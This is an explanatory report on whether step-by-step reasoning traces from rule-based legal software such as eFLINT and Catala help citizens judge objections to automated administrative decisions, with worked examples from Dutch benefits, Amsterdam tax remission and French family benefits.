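# Explaining automated administrative decisions to citizens: what step-by-step reasoning traces can and cannot show

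## Automated decisions, objections and reasoning traces

An administrative decision is a ruling by a public authority on a particular case, such as granting a benefit, setting a tax or refusing a permit. Governments around the world began to hand part of this work to software in the mid-1980s, according to *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023). Some of these systems can display a reasoning trace, which is a record of the steps that led from the facts of a case to its outcome. Steketee, Verheijen and van Binsbergen (2025) describe such a system in *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* and expect it to help civil servants and citizens judge whether an objection is necessary. An objection is a request that the authority reconsider its own decision, usually before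 any appeal to a court. How far a trace can help with that judgement depends on what went wrong in the decision and on who is reading it.

### Who decides, and by what kind of rule

An automated decision is a decision on a person's case that software makes instead of a human. For example, the Sociale Verzekeringsbank (SVB), which pays Dutch child benefit, makes 90 per cent of its child benefit decisions completely automatically, according to *Child benefit*, SVB's entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms. The software combines municipal population records with SVB's records of who has national insurance cover, and runs them through a decision tree. If a family has another child or moves house within the Netherlands, the change normally goes through without an official looking at it. When the software cannot process an application, staff take over the file.

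Decision support software proposes or checks a decision that an official then takes. In the United Kingdom, people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance. A model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) passes high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, the employee sees no risk score, is not told that the model referred the request, and also receives requests from a randomised control group. DWP says the arrangement involves no automated decision-making, but the record also mentions requests that are "approved automatically", so employees seem to decide only the requests that some check has picked out.

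There are several degrees between these two arrangements. Internetconsultatie.nl's *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, a Dutch government discussion paper written while the EU was still finalising its AI Act, reproduces a scale drawn up by the Council of State, the country's legislative adviser and a supreme administrative court. On this scale, software may supply everything an official needs for the decision, information on only one aspect, or patterns in data that may never lead to a decision. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) also counts decision support as automated decision-making, even where a person relies on the output only in part. That wide definition suits an audit of a whole organisation, but the narrow one is more useful to someone who has received a refusal letter, because it establishes whether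 any official looked at the case before the letter was sent.

The two examples also differ in where their rules come from. SVB uses a rule-based system, for which people translated the General Child Benefit Act into rules that a computer can run. Such a translation is called an encoding. DWP uses a learned model, which is trained on past requests and their outcomes to find a pattern that the software then applies to new requests. Accordingly, SVB argues that its software follows the law, while DWP argues that its model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random sample.

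Both rule-based and learned systems can make decisions or only advise. Research for the Dutch government found that most systems in public administration were rule-based, but that learned elements were becoming more common in care, infrastructure, criminal investigation and supervision. Reasoning traces come mainly from rule-based systems, where each step corresponds to a rule that someone wrote and that a reader can compare with the statute. A fraud probability computed from past cases is not based on a written rule, so a reader cannot check it this way.

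### From application to court

The Netherlands regulates objections in one general statute, the *General Administrative Law Act* (wetten.overheid.nl). The procedure described below follows its text as of early 2023. Suppose a father who has recently returned from abroad applies to SVB for child benefit. SVB refuses because its records show no national insurance cover for him.

Before deciding, SVB must gather the relevant facts. If it plans to refuse because data contradict what the father wrote on his form, it should normally let him respond first. The Act allows an exception for decisions about money if an objection is possible and can completely undo the harm. The father may therefore first learn of the contradiction from the refusal letter.

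The letter must give reasons, name the legal provision where possible, and state where and by when he can object. He has six weeks to object, counted from the day after SVB sends the letter. According to Government.nl's *Objecting to a decision made by a public authority*, he addresses the objection to SVB itself. He must state his grounds, but if he leaves them out, SVB has to give him a chance to add them before it can refuse to consider the objection for that reason. He pays no fee, and the refusal normally stays in force while the objection is pending.

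SVB then offers him a hearing, unless the objection is clearly unfounded or another exception applies, and lets him see the case documents for at least a week beforehand. It reconsiders the decision and replaces it if it finds reason to. It has six weeks from the end of the objection period to do this, or twelve if an advisory committee is involved, and it can add six more. If SVB dismisses the objection, the father usually has another six weeks to go to court, according to Rechtspraak's *If you disagree with a decision by a government organisation*. If he had not objected and had no good excuse, the court would not hear his case.

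Some of this may change. In *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, the Dutch interior minister, Heerma (2026), told parliament in June that the government would revise important parts of a bill that would strengthen the Act's safeguards and introduce it in stages.

Other countries arrange the stages differently, though internal review often comes first. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes the Australian system, in which the agency usually reviews its own decision, an external body can review it again, and court review is separate. The agency and the external body carry out merits review, which means they consider facts, law and policy to decide whether the decision was right, and can make a new one. The court considers only whether the decision-making was lawful, and it can send the case back but cannot decide it afresh.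 *Designing for Contestation* also asks whether an algorithm carrying out internal review would simply return the same decision. A rule-based system would, because the same rules applied to the same data give the same result. Reconsideration therefore adds something only if a person re-examines the data, the legal categories or the rules.

### What a person needs to know within six weeks

The father has to decide by the deadline whether objecting is worth the trouble, but he does not have to prove his case by then. To decide, he needs to know which facts SVB used and where it got them, because he may be the only person who can tell that they are wrong. He also needs to know which legal condition he failed and how SVB applied it to his circumstances. It also helps to know whether a correction would change the outcome. For example, correcting the record to show that he was insured would not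 help him if his child is over the age limit.

The letter is important because the Act's right to inspect the case documents before a hearing arises only once he has objected, which is too late to help him decide whether to object. He can ask for his personal data under data protection law, but that takes a separate request while the six weeks run. The Dutch Council of State recognised a similar difficulty in a 2018 ruling, summarised on Internetconsultatie.nl, about software that calculates nitrogen deposition. It held that authorities must provide the case-specific input data without being asked, partly so that those affected can decide whether to appeal.

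In principle, it makes sense to object when in doubt, because there is no fee even if the objection fails, and someone who doesn't object in time usually can't go to court later. But objecting takes time and some confidence, and six weeks is short for a person who must first work out what the letter means.

### State, trace, explanation and statement of reasons

The state of a case is everything the system holds to be true, false or unknown about it at one moment. In the father's case, the state might include "child under eighteen: true", "child lives in the household: true", "father insured: false" and "family benefit from another country: unknown". *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) treats a case this way. eFLINT is a programming language for legal norms, and the system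 that Steketee and colleagues built runs on it. A state in eFLINT assigns truth values to facts, and each event moves the case from one state to the next. For yes-or-no facts, the tool of Steketee and colleagues gives the official three buttons: true, false and unknown. The unknown option matters because a gap in the insurance records leaves the father's cover unknown, and a system that stores it as false draws a conclusion the records don't support.

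A trace is the ordered record of the steps by which the system reached a state or a result. For the father it might run as follows:

1. The population register supplied the child's date of birth.
2. The age rule set "child under eighteen" to true.
3. The insurance records returned no entry for the father.
4. The insurance rule set "father insured" to false.
5. The entitlement rule, which requires both conditions, produced a refusal.

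A real trace can be far longer, and much of it will be of no interest to him.

An explanation is the information that someone selects from the trace and other sources and gives to a particular person. Zuurmond and colleagues, most of whom work at the Dutch tax administration, break the task into three questions: what to include, how to convey it, and how to adapt it to the recipient. In their example, a taxpayer asks why they owe interest. The system shows a support employee the rule, a link to the law and the conditions that were met, such as an overdue payment. The employee then explains this to the taxpayer. The same answer is also available in a version that shows the full trace.

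An explanation can also be counterfactual, meaning it states which change in the facts would have changed the result: "had you been insured from March, you would have received the benefit". An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the result. A letter telling the father that his child was too old would be clear but unfaithful, because insurance was the reason for the refusal.

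A statement of reasons sets out the grounds that administrative law requires an authority to give for its decision. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) defines the duty as covering the legal grounds and how they interact with the relevant facts, so that the affected citizen can understand and contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues report that in Australia such a statement should contain findings on the material facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights takes the Dutch duty to mean that a reader must be able to reconstruct the decision logically from the reasons given. A reasoning trace supplies much of the material for such a statement, but not necessarily all of it. For instance, the tool that Steketee and colleagues built does not yet link its steps to articles of law.

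The father could receive a complete trace and a clear, faithful explanation of a decision that was still wrong, for example because the insurance records had missed his job.

### Five ways a decision can be wrong

A warranted objection is an objection to a decision that contains an error of fact, law, procedure or judgement. Five kinds of error cover the ground:

1. **Wrong or missing facts:** the insurance records omit the father's job.
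2. **Facts in the wrong legal category:** SVB has the right facts about his home and work, but wrongly concludes that he is not a resident in the legal sense.
3. **A statute misread or wrongly encoded:** the software demands both residence and employment where the statute accepts either.
4. **Rules run wrongly or a procedural step missed:** the software applies an outdated version of the rules, or SVB skips a hearing that it owed him.
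5. **Discretion or proportionality not exercised:** the law leaves room to weigh his circumstances against the purpose of the rule, and nobody does.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues distinguish three activities, which help show where these errors arise. Interpretation turns a legal text into norms. Qualification establishes the facts of a case in the law's terms, though this report uses the word more narrowly, for deciding which legal category the facts fall under. Assessment applies the norms to the facts. Interpretation and qualification require legal judgement and can be disputed in court. Once people have settled both, a computer can carry out assessment without ambiguity. The first three kinds of error can therefore enter before the software starts the assessment. SVB writes in its register entry that it makes no difference whether a human or an algorithm does the assessment, since both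 follow the law. This is true only if the encoding matches the law and the data match the person's circumstances.

Whether an encoding is wrong can be open to argument. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares different encodings of the same provisions by the decisions they produce. It reports one plain mistake, in which an encoding had turned a rule about the burden of proof into an extra condition. It also reports a disagreement about the scope of an exception for law enforcement, where the European Commission and the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch read the text differently. Someone who raises an objection of this second kind is asking the authority to change its reading of the law, and inspecting the software cannot settle that.

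Not every warranted objection succeeds. Under the Dutch Act, an authority may uphold a decision that breached the rules if it is plausible that the breach did not harm the people concerned.

Different readers can notice different errors. The father knows whether he had a job in March, but he is unlikely to know that the statute accepts residence or employment. The official who handles his objection may know the statute well but cannot see a job that is missing from the records. Cobbe and colleagues, writing mainly about learned models, also caution that problems often begin outside the model, in the purposes and assumptions of the people who deploy it, and that too much information can obscure a process as effectively as too little. The expectation that seeing the steps makes objections easier to judge therefore has to be tested separately for each of the five errors and each kind of reader.

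## How a rule-based system records a case and its steps

Before a step can appear in a trace, someone has to encode the rule behind it. Steketee and colleagues encoded rules in eFLINT for a case management tool. The tool shows an official the details of a case next to buttons for possible actions, and uses the rules to work out which actions are allowed at that moment. Their example is the remission of municipal taxes in Amsterdam, in which the city cancels all or part of a tax bill for someone who cannot afford it.

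### From legal text to runnable rules

eFLINT is short for "executable FLINT". FLINT, the Formal Language for the Interpretation of Normative Texts, is a notation for legal experts, who go through a legal text sentence by sentence, look for actions, duties, actors and facts, and copy the relevant phrases into a form called a frame. In an example from Van Binsbergen and colleagues, the frame for conducting a marriage lists who performs the act (a priest, for instance), whom it affects (the spouses), what it creates (a valid marriage) and what it ends (the marriage attempt).

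Software can turn such a frame into eFLINT code automatically, but a programmer usually has to complete the code. In the marriage example, the generated code allows for many couples but only one valid marriage, because the frame treats "valid marriage" as a single yes-or-no fact. The programmer can either limit the system to one couple at a time or record a marriage for each couple, and the statute does not determine which option to choose. An encoding therefore contains some decisions that a lawyer comparing it with the legal text would not expect.

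Legal experts are meant to write FLINT, and software experts eFLINT. When ICTU, an IT organisation within the Dutch government, tried out an editor for both, its experts found the languages useful for interpreting laws, but dividing the work this way made it difficult for the two groups to work together. Van Binsbergen and colleagues concede that eFLINT is not user-friendly enough for lawyers without software experience. Lawyers, who are the most likely to notice a misread statute, may therefore be unable to check the code that runs.

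### Facts, actions and duties

A fact in eFLINT is anything that can be true or false of a case, such as "pension age reached". When an official records an income of 1,610 euros, the fact "income is 1,610" becomes true. If the programmer has declared income as a variable, which can have only one value at a time, the new figure replaces any earlier one.

Some facts come from people or registers. Others come from derivation rules, which infer new facts from existing ones. For example, a rule could use a person's age and household to infer which income limit applies. A value that someone supplies directly takes priority over a derived one, so a reader checking a fact needs to know where it came from.

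An action has preconditions, which must be true for the action to be permitted, and postconditions, which are the changes it makes. In the remission example, the action is granting a request, with the official as the actor and the applicant as the recipient. The precondition is that the applicant's income is no higher than the income limit, and the postcondition is that remission has been granted. An action is enabled if the rules make it available to the actor and all its preconditions are true.

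eFLINT also separates what a person physically does from the legal effect of doing it. The official's button stands for sending an approval letter, which is a physical action. Steketee and colleagues link it to the legal action of granting the request, so that pressing the button triggers both.

A duty has a holder, who must do something, and a claimant, who is entitled to it. This pairing comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. *eFLINT* (2020), which introduced the language, describes the language's two foundations as Hohfeld's framework and the transition system, a mathematical model of how something moves from one state to the next. In the remission example, a duty to process the application arises as soon as someone applies.

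A programmer can attach violation conditions to a duty, such as a missed deadline. Steketee and colleagues attached none to the duty to process an application, so under their model an official could leave an application untouched for a year and the system would record no violation of that duty.

### States and traces

eFLINT stores a state as a finite list of facts marked true or false, and any fact that is not on the list is unknown. When someone performs an action, its postconditions change the list. This change is called a transition, and it carries the names of the actions that caused it. An eFLINT trace is a sequence of transitions from some starting state.

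After an action changes the list, derivation rules fill in whatever follows from it within the same state, without causing a transition of their own. An eFLINT trace can therefore contain "the official entered the income" and "the official sent the letter", but it has no separate step for inferring the income limit from the applicant's age. The child benefit trace in the previous section was more detailed because it had separate lines for the age rule and the insurance rule. If a programmer wrote those two as derivation rules in eFLINT, their lines would disappear from the trace, but their results would still be visible in the state.

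### A request for remission, step by step

Suppose a woman under pension age asks Amsterdam to cancel her waste collection charge. The charge is 352 euros for a person living alone and 469 euros for a larger household, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *paying the waste collection charge*. Her recorded income is 1,610 euros a month. Steketee and colleagues' model has an income limit of 1,574.

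The woman is fictional, and the published code is only a fragment of the model. The table below therefore assumes that the limit of 1,574 applies to her, that the official can grant the application once she has made it, that her income is unknown until someone enters it, and that either decision ends the duty to process her application.

| Step | Duty to process | Pension age reached | Income | Remission granted | Granting the request |
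|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | unknown | unknown | no | not available |
| 1. She applies | yes | unknown | unknown | no | undecided |
| 2. The official enters that she is under pension age | yes | false | unknown | no | undecided |
| 3. The official enters her income | yes | false | 1,610 | no | disabled |
| 4a. The official refuses | no | false | 1,610 | no | not available |
| 4b. The official grants anyway | no | false | 1,610 | yes | done, with a violation |

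Rows 4a and 4b are alternatives. Each row is a state, and the trace consists of the steps between them.

After step 3, the reasoner (the program that applies the rules) compares her income of 1,610 euros with the limit of 1,574 euros. The precondition fails, which disables granting, and the tool shows the approval letter button in red instead of dark blue. Her income is 36 euros too high, and someone could later use that figure in a counterfactual explanation.

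### Granting against the rules

The official can still press the red button. The tool then asks for confirmation. If the official confirms, eFLINT raises a violation, but the action still takes effect and remission is granted in the next state.

Since the 2023 version of eFLINT, actions have always taken effect, whether or not they are permitted. Van Binsbergen and colleagues chose this to keep permission separate from power. For example, an official who wrongly grants a request has broken a rule, but the applicant has still received a decision. The researchers also argue that software cannot prevent every violation in advance, since people interpret norms differently and two norms can conflict in the same case. Programmers can still write a rule so that an action takes effect only when it is enabled.

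With this design, anyone reviewing the case later can see what the official actually did, but the record does not include the official's reason. The woman may have just lost her job, so that the recorded income was out of date, or the official may have clicked on the wrong case. In *Automating Compliance in Government Organisations using eFLINT*, the thesis that led to the tool, Verheijen (2024) asked who may depart from the normal path and whether they should have to give a reason. Steketee and colleagues describe a confirmation prompt but no field for reasons, and their tool cannot yet enforce a rule that a second official must approve an action.

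A citizen is more likely to worry about the opposite mistake, a wrongful refusal. Suppose the woman's income is 1,500 euros and the official refuses her request. Granting was enabled, which means only that the official was allowed to grant it. The system would record a violation only if the code included a precondition for refusal or a duty to grant the request when the applicant qualifies, and the published code has neither. Treating remission as optional has some legal basis, since Gemeente Zoetermeer, another Dutch municipality, describes it as a power and not an obligation. But municipalities also follow detailed national rules on income and assets, and an official who ignores them can make a wrong decision without a model like this one recording a violation.

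### Unknown or false

eFLINT has two ways of treating a fact that nobody has entered. If the programmer declares a type of fact as closed, a missing fact counts as false. If the type is open, a missing fact stays unknown, and the reasoning stops when a rule needs it.

Suppose a man who has reached pension age has an income of 1,610 euros. The rule sets the income limit at 1,700 euros (an invented figure) for applicants who have reached pension age and 1,574 euros for those who have not. The official has entered the man's income but forgotten to enter his age.

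With a closed type, "pension age reached" counts as false because nobody recorded it. The rule therefore selects 1,574, and granting is disabled even though the applicant qualifies. Nobody stated that he was under pension age, so the trace contains no step that records this. If he checked the recorded steps for a mistake, he would find only correct entries, because the mistake is a missing entry.

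Steketee and colleagues declared age and pension age as open types, so an official can leave them blank while collecting the rest of the file. If the reasoning requires one of these facts before it has been supplied, eFLINT interrupts the reasoning and reports which fact is missing. Once the official supplies the man's age, the rule selects 1,700 and granting is enabled.

Types are closed by default, so the programmer must deliberately open those that hold personal data to treat it more safely. Van Binsbergen and colleagues suggest opening the types for facts that the rules never change, because those facts come from outside the system. This is sensible for age, income and household. Closed types suit facts that the procedure itself creates. If no official has granted remission, for example, the system can safely treat "remission granted" as false.

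eFLINT also distinguishes between making a fact false and making it unknown again. Suppose the official learns that a document proving the man's age belongs to someone else. Marking "pension age reached" as false would replace one unsupported claim with another. The language has a separate operation, called obfuscate, that removes the truth value altogether, so that the next rule to need the fact stops and asks for it.

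An open type cannot guarantee that the answer is right. An official can choose "false" without checking, to move the case along, and the reasoning will continue. But the trace will record that answer, and the applicant can dispute it.

### How the example compares with the real test

The figure of 1,574 is unsuitable for working out whether someone qualifies. Steketee and colleagues based their model on information that Amsterdam published in 2024, and they label the figure "income limit no retirement partner" without explaining which households it covers. The figure also differs from the national figures of the time. *Normbedragen geautomatiseerde kwijtscheldingstoets september 2024 tot en met februari 2025* (2024), from VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, gives monthly limits of 1,776 euros for couples under pension age and 1,244 euros for single people.

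The amounts have since risen. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening kwijtschelding gemeentelijke belastingen Amsterdam 2026* (2026) lets applicants keep 100 per cent of the social assistance norm for living costs, compared with the national default of 90 per cent. Gemeente Dinkelland's *Normbedragen kwijtschelding belastingen per 1 juli 2026* (2026) puts the full norm for a couple under pension age at 2,027.79 euros from July 2026. If the woman in the example had a partner and their joint income were 1,610 euros, they would now be well below that amount. A system that still used the old limit would disable granting, and its trace would accurately report a comparison with the outdated limit.

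A programmer can change the limit in the model, even for cases that are already open. The tool stores which version of the model each case uses, so a reviewer can find out which rules applied if the authority keeps the old versions. Renaming or removing a fact is riskier, because the stored case may then refer to something that no longer exists. Van Binsbergen and colleagues have not yet shown how to move old cases to rules with a different structure.

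The real test also covers more than income. The Inlichtingenbureau, which checks data for municipalities, runs the test automatically and sends its advice to the municipality, which then decides. According to VNG, the test uses income from two months earlier, bank balances from 31 December of the previous year and current vehicle records. A car less than nine years old is an obstacle to automatic remission, and so is an Audi or a BMW of any age. A very low income also leads to negative advice, because a household could hardly live on it and may have other income that the records don't show.

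The model of Steketee and colleagues has limits for both income and capital, but the published condition for granting a request tests only income. A trace of a real case would have to include several more conditions, with data from different dates. It might also have to include both an automated and a manual test. VNG warns that the automated test leaves out holiday pay while the manual one includes it, so a person can pass the first and fail the second.

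### The claim about objections

Steketee and colleagues base their claim about objections on the reasoner's ability to explain step by step how a case reached its current state. The claim is plausible in a simple case. If the woman sees that the official recorded an income of 1,610 euros, but her payslip shows 1,510, she can tell that the recorded figure is wrong and that the correct one is below the limit. She needs no legal training, because she knows her income and the rule just compares two numbers.

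However, Steketee and colleagues did not test the claim. The tool is based on Verheijen's interviews with seven people who handle cases or turn policies into procedures and software, so its requirements came from the people who would operate it and not from applicants.

The example also does not fit the claim exactly. At present, a person who disagrees with a remission decision files an administrative appeal with a different administrative body, rather than an objection with the authority that made the decision. According to a letter to parliament published by Officiële bekendmakingen (2023), an objection procedure will replace this appeal, followed by access to the tax courts. The regulation of the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), the Dutch state secretary for finance, adapts the national remission rules to this change from 1 January 2027. Under either procedure, the applicant faces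 much the same practical question of whether the decision contains a mistake worth challenging.

Steketee and colleagues concede two limitations that affect the answer. The first is the lack of links to articles of law, which most interviewees had said they needed. Without such a link, the woman can check her income against her payslip, but she can't check the limit of 1,574 she is shown or see where it comes from. An official handling her complaint could look it up, but would first have to work out which regulation the programmer had used.

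The second limitation is that the reasoning is not always presented in a way people can understand. The paper does not report which readers had difficulty or how often. This is still a significant concession, because the paper's claim depends on people understanding the steps.

### What later work has changed

Steketee and colleagues presented the tool at a workshop in December 2024. The 2026 version of the paper by van Binsbergen and colleagues covers the tool and eFLINT's development since then, and suggests that both limitations remain.

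FLINT frames contain references to the legal text, and a separate prototype links fragments of eFLINT code to the sources they interpret. Van Binsbergen and colleagues do not report that anyone has added such links to the case management tool.

A more basic problem for comprehensibility is that neither of the two programs that run eFLINT can report how a fact came to be true or false. Van Binsbergen and colleagues consider such a report, which would list the rules and statements that led to the fact, essential for explaining decisions. It is difficult to produce, partly because a conclusion can depend on the absence of a fact, as with the man whose age nobody entered. The original program does keep a history of the states it has passed through. A user can return to an earlier state and try a different action, which helps in tracing causes and effects, but van Binsbergen and colleagues describe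 this history as less detailed than the missing report.

The reasoner can therefore only partly explain how a case reached its current state. It can show that the official entered an income of 1,610 euros and that granting was then disabled. But if the woman asks why the limit is 1,574, and the limit comes from a derivation rule, somebody has to read the code to find out. That question is probably more useful to her, because she already knows what she earns.

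Later work has made the conclusions themselves more reliable. The original program could mishandle rules that depend on something being false. Van Binsbergen and colleagues give the example of a rule that makes a bidder the auctioneer if nobody else is. With two bidders, the program picked one, and a reader could not predict which from the rules. A trace of that result would have presented an arbitrary choice as if it followed from the rules. Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios*, gave the language a new formal meaning and built a second program on Clingo, an existing logic solver. Given the same rule, the new program finds two possible answers, so the programmer can see that the rule is faulty.

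The new program is also faster, taking between about 0.5 and 3.7 seconds in three test scenarios from a Dutch data-exchange platform, compared with 15 to 19 seconds for the original. But it does not yet support open types, so it cannot pause to request a missing fact. An authority that used it for remission cases would need another way to ensure that a missing age did not count as false.

The data exchange platform, released in October 2025, is the most mature application of eFLINT so far, and its rules concern data sharing between organisations. The case management tool is still a proof of concept.

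## How a benefit calculation with exceptions can be traced

Many administrative decisions set an amount rather than answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an official may cancel a tax bill. A mother who expected a benefit of 260 euros a month and receives 200 needs to know which rule set the amount. eFLINT cannot show this when the amount comes from a derivation rule. Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law from the French research institute Inria, can link each figure to the legal provision behind it.

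### General rules and exceptions

Statutes usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later, so reading only the general rule may give the wrong answer. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), the paper that introduced the language of that name, illustrates this with section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, on profit from selling a home. Paragraph (a) leaves the profit untaxed if the seller owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the untaxed amount at $250,000, and (b)(2) raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. Paragraph (b)(3) withdraws the whole exemption from anyone who has already used it in the past two years.

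In most programming languages, the programmer would have to turn this order around and list the special cases first. Catala keeps the order of the statute by using default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception defeats it. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had argued that a version of this logic with ranked rules suits statutes best. In Catala, the definition of a value has this form:

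⟨ exceptions | condition :– result ⟩

The program evaluates the exceptions first, and there are four possible outcomes:

- Exactly one exception gives a value. That value replaces the general result.
- No exception gives a value and the condition is true. The general result applies.
- No exception gives a value and the condition is false. The definition gives no value, and the program stops if it needs one.
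- Two or more exceptions give a value. The program stops and reports a conflict.

An exception has the same form as a general rule, so it can have exceptions of its own.

### A worked calculation

Suppose that an invented child allowance has four articles:

1. The monthly allowance is the rate multiplied by the number of dependent children.
2. The rate is 100 euros.
3. For a parent who lives alone, the rate is 130 euros.
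4. For a parent who earns more than 4,000 euros a month, the rate is 60 euros.

Articles 3 and 4 are both exceptions to Article 2. A father who lives alone and earns 4,500 euros meets the conditions of both, and the text does not specify which one takes precedence. Catala would stop and print an error message that names both articles and shows the two lines of code.

Catala's online tutorial resolves a similar conflict in a fictional tax code, where one article lowers the tax rate for large families and the next exempts people on low incomes. It gives priority to the exemption because that article comes later and is better for the taxpayer. For the father, these two reasons point in opposite directions, since Article 4 comes later but Article 3 is better for him. If he has two children, he receives 120 euros under Article 4 and 260 under Article 3. A lawyer has to choose, and the programmer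 then marks one article as an exception to the other. If they choose Article 4, the definition of the rate becomes:

⟨ ⟨ ⟨ | income > 4,000 :– 60 ⟩ | lives alone :– 130 ⟩ | true :– 100 ⟩

Article 4 is innermost, so the program tries it first. Article 2 is outermost, and its condition is always true. The father's trace would show that Article 4 set his rate, but it would not include the lawyer's reason for ranking it above Article 3.

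A conflict like this appears only when a case meets both conditions, so programmers need to test the program on unusual households before real ones apply. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that automates such testing.

Now take a mother with two children who lives alone and earns 2,400 euros. The authority's records still list a partner who has moved out. A full trace of her allowance looks like this:

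| Step | Source | Test or calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Article 4 | Is 2,400 more than 4,000? No | Exception does not apply |
| 2 | Article 3 | Does she live alone? Recorded as no | Exception does not apply |
| 3 | Article 2 | No condition to meet | Rate is 100 euros |
| 4 | Article 1 | 2 × 100 | Allowance is 200 euros |

She needs to see step 2. She knows that she lives alone, and Article 3 would give her 260 euros. Steps 3 and 4 contain every number in the sum, but they would look correct to her because she has two children and Article 2 sets the rate at 100 euros.

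Catala's own tools might not show her step 2. When a programmer runs a test case, the interpreter (the program that executes the code directly) prints a log. According to Merigoux and colleagues, the log lists each definition "taken", with its position in the code and in the statute, but leaves out the exceptions that failed.

Catala's separate "explain" command draws a graph of the formulas behind a result. It hides conditions unless the programmer asks for them (*explain.ml*). Even then, version 0.9.0 leaves out any exception that did not apply. If the programmer had written Article 3 as an "if … else" formula, the graph could include the condition that was not met. How the programmer wrote the rule would therefore partly determine what the mother could learn from the graph.

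Missing facts are a smaller problem in Catala than with eFLINT's closed types, but they can still cause errors. A Catala program stops if it needs an input that nobody supplied. But a yes-or-no condition that the program computes is false unless some rule makes it true. If the program inferred "lives alone" from other records, a gap in its rules could deny the claimant the higher rate without any error message.

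### Writing the code beside the law

A Catala programmer pastes the text of the statute into the source file and writes the code for each article directly below it, a practice called literate programming. Because the file keeps the statute's headings, the compiler (the program that translates the code into another programming language) can match each line to its article. In the graph that the explain command produces, each step includes these headings and a link to the line of code. An official could move from the mother's rate of 100 euros to the text of Article 2, which is the kind of link that most of Verheijen's interviewees wanted.

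This depends on how Catala handles exceptions, which lets each article have its own piece of code and its own citation. In another language, the programmer would probably combine Articles 2, 3 and 4 in a single formula, and a trace could then cite only the three articles together. Separating the articles also makes it easier to find the code that needs changing when the legislature amends one.

A citation shows where the programmer put the code, but not whether the code is a correct reading of the law. Sometimes it leads to the wrong text. For example, section 121 requires two years of ownership, while the code requires 730 days. That number depends on a separate regulation, which defines a year as 365 days for this purpose, so a reader who followed the citation to section 121 would not find it.

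Merigoux and colleagues also used proof-checking software to prove that a central step in translating Catala into an ordinary programming language preserves the result. The proof starts from the Catala code, so it cannot show that the code matches the statute. Lawyers have to check that by reading the two side by side.

The same researchers tested this with 18 law students who had never programmed. The students heard an introduction, read the code for the first paragraph of section 121 for ten minutes, and answered questions before and after a 15-minute discussion. The researchers had planted a bug by reversing a comparison sign. After the discussion, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Two of them had spotted the bug, but the other five were willing to certify a faulty program, even with the law in front of them. The researchers find the results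 encouraging after a two-hour session, though they admit that the study lacks scientific rigour.

### French family benefits

To test Catala on a complete benefit, Merigoux and colleagues encoded French family benefits, which depend mainly on the number of dependent children. The calculation has four stages:

1. Count the children who qualify, given their age and their own income.
2. Set a base amount from the household's income, its location and a coefficient that the government updates every year.
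3. Adjust the amount if the parents alternate custody or social services have custody.
4. Apply special rules if a child is exactly at the age limit or the household's income is just above a threshold.

The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. The program has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law, with 63 variables and 83 definitions and rules. It powers an online simulator, and comparing the program with the official simulator's code revealed an error in the official code.

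The interpreter takes about 150 milliseconds to calculate one household's benefit, so computing time is unlikely to prevent an authority from producing a trace for every decision. Merigoux and colleagues thought the interpreter's log could easily be extended into a full legal explanation for citizens.

### catala-explain

Catala's developers began such an extension in May 2023. CatalaLang's *catala-explain* (2023) is a module that builds explanations from the trace of a Catala program. Its listed components include a library for writing Word documents, which suggests that the explanation was meant to be a document someone could send or file. The developers also used the module to build a website, which CatalaLang's *catala-dsfr* (2023) describes as a prototype for generating individual explanations automatically. France's interministerial digital directorate funded the research project behind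 it, according to Catala's notes on the website's code.

The module does not seem to be maintained. In June 2026, CatalaLang's record still showed no changes to its code since January 2024. The website's code last changed in June 2024. The module also relies on a component from the Catala 0.8 period. Since then, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of @catala-lang/french-law*, the developers have reworked how Catala produces traces and added a standard data format for them. An authority wanting to use catala-explain today would probably have to update it first. No authority appears to use it for real decisions, although a French government website has hosted the prototype as a demonstration.

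Catala is still under active development. CatalaLang's *Version 1.2.0*, a pre-release from June 2026, lets programmers display all the exceptions to a variable as a graph in their code editor. The developers have also improved the explain command since its first release. These tools help the people who write the rules. The explain command works only on a test case whose facts are already in the program, so an authority would need more software to run it on a citizen's file.

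### How long a real trace becomes

The mother's trace had four lines because her allowance had four articles. The family benefits program has 83 definitions and rules, so a trace with one line for each could have 83 lines, or more if the program repeats a step for each child.

Some statutes make a trace longer by requiring a calculation for a hypothetical situation. If a married couple does not qualify for the $500,000 cap in section 121, their cap is the sum of the caps each spouse would have if they had never married. A trace of their tax would therefore include steps that treat them as unmarried, which could look like a mistake to a couple who did not know this rule.

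French housing benefit is much larger, with more than 5.5 million recipients and a cost of about 18 billion euros a year. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, collected 106 pages of legislation and regulations and implemented them in 7,000 lines of Catala code. The interleaved law and code filled 285 pages. A later version, *Implémentation de texte législatif* (2022), has a table of contents of about ten pages, followed by 26 pages that set out the data and calculations before the first article. It also includes code for family benefits and the minimum wage.

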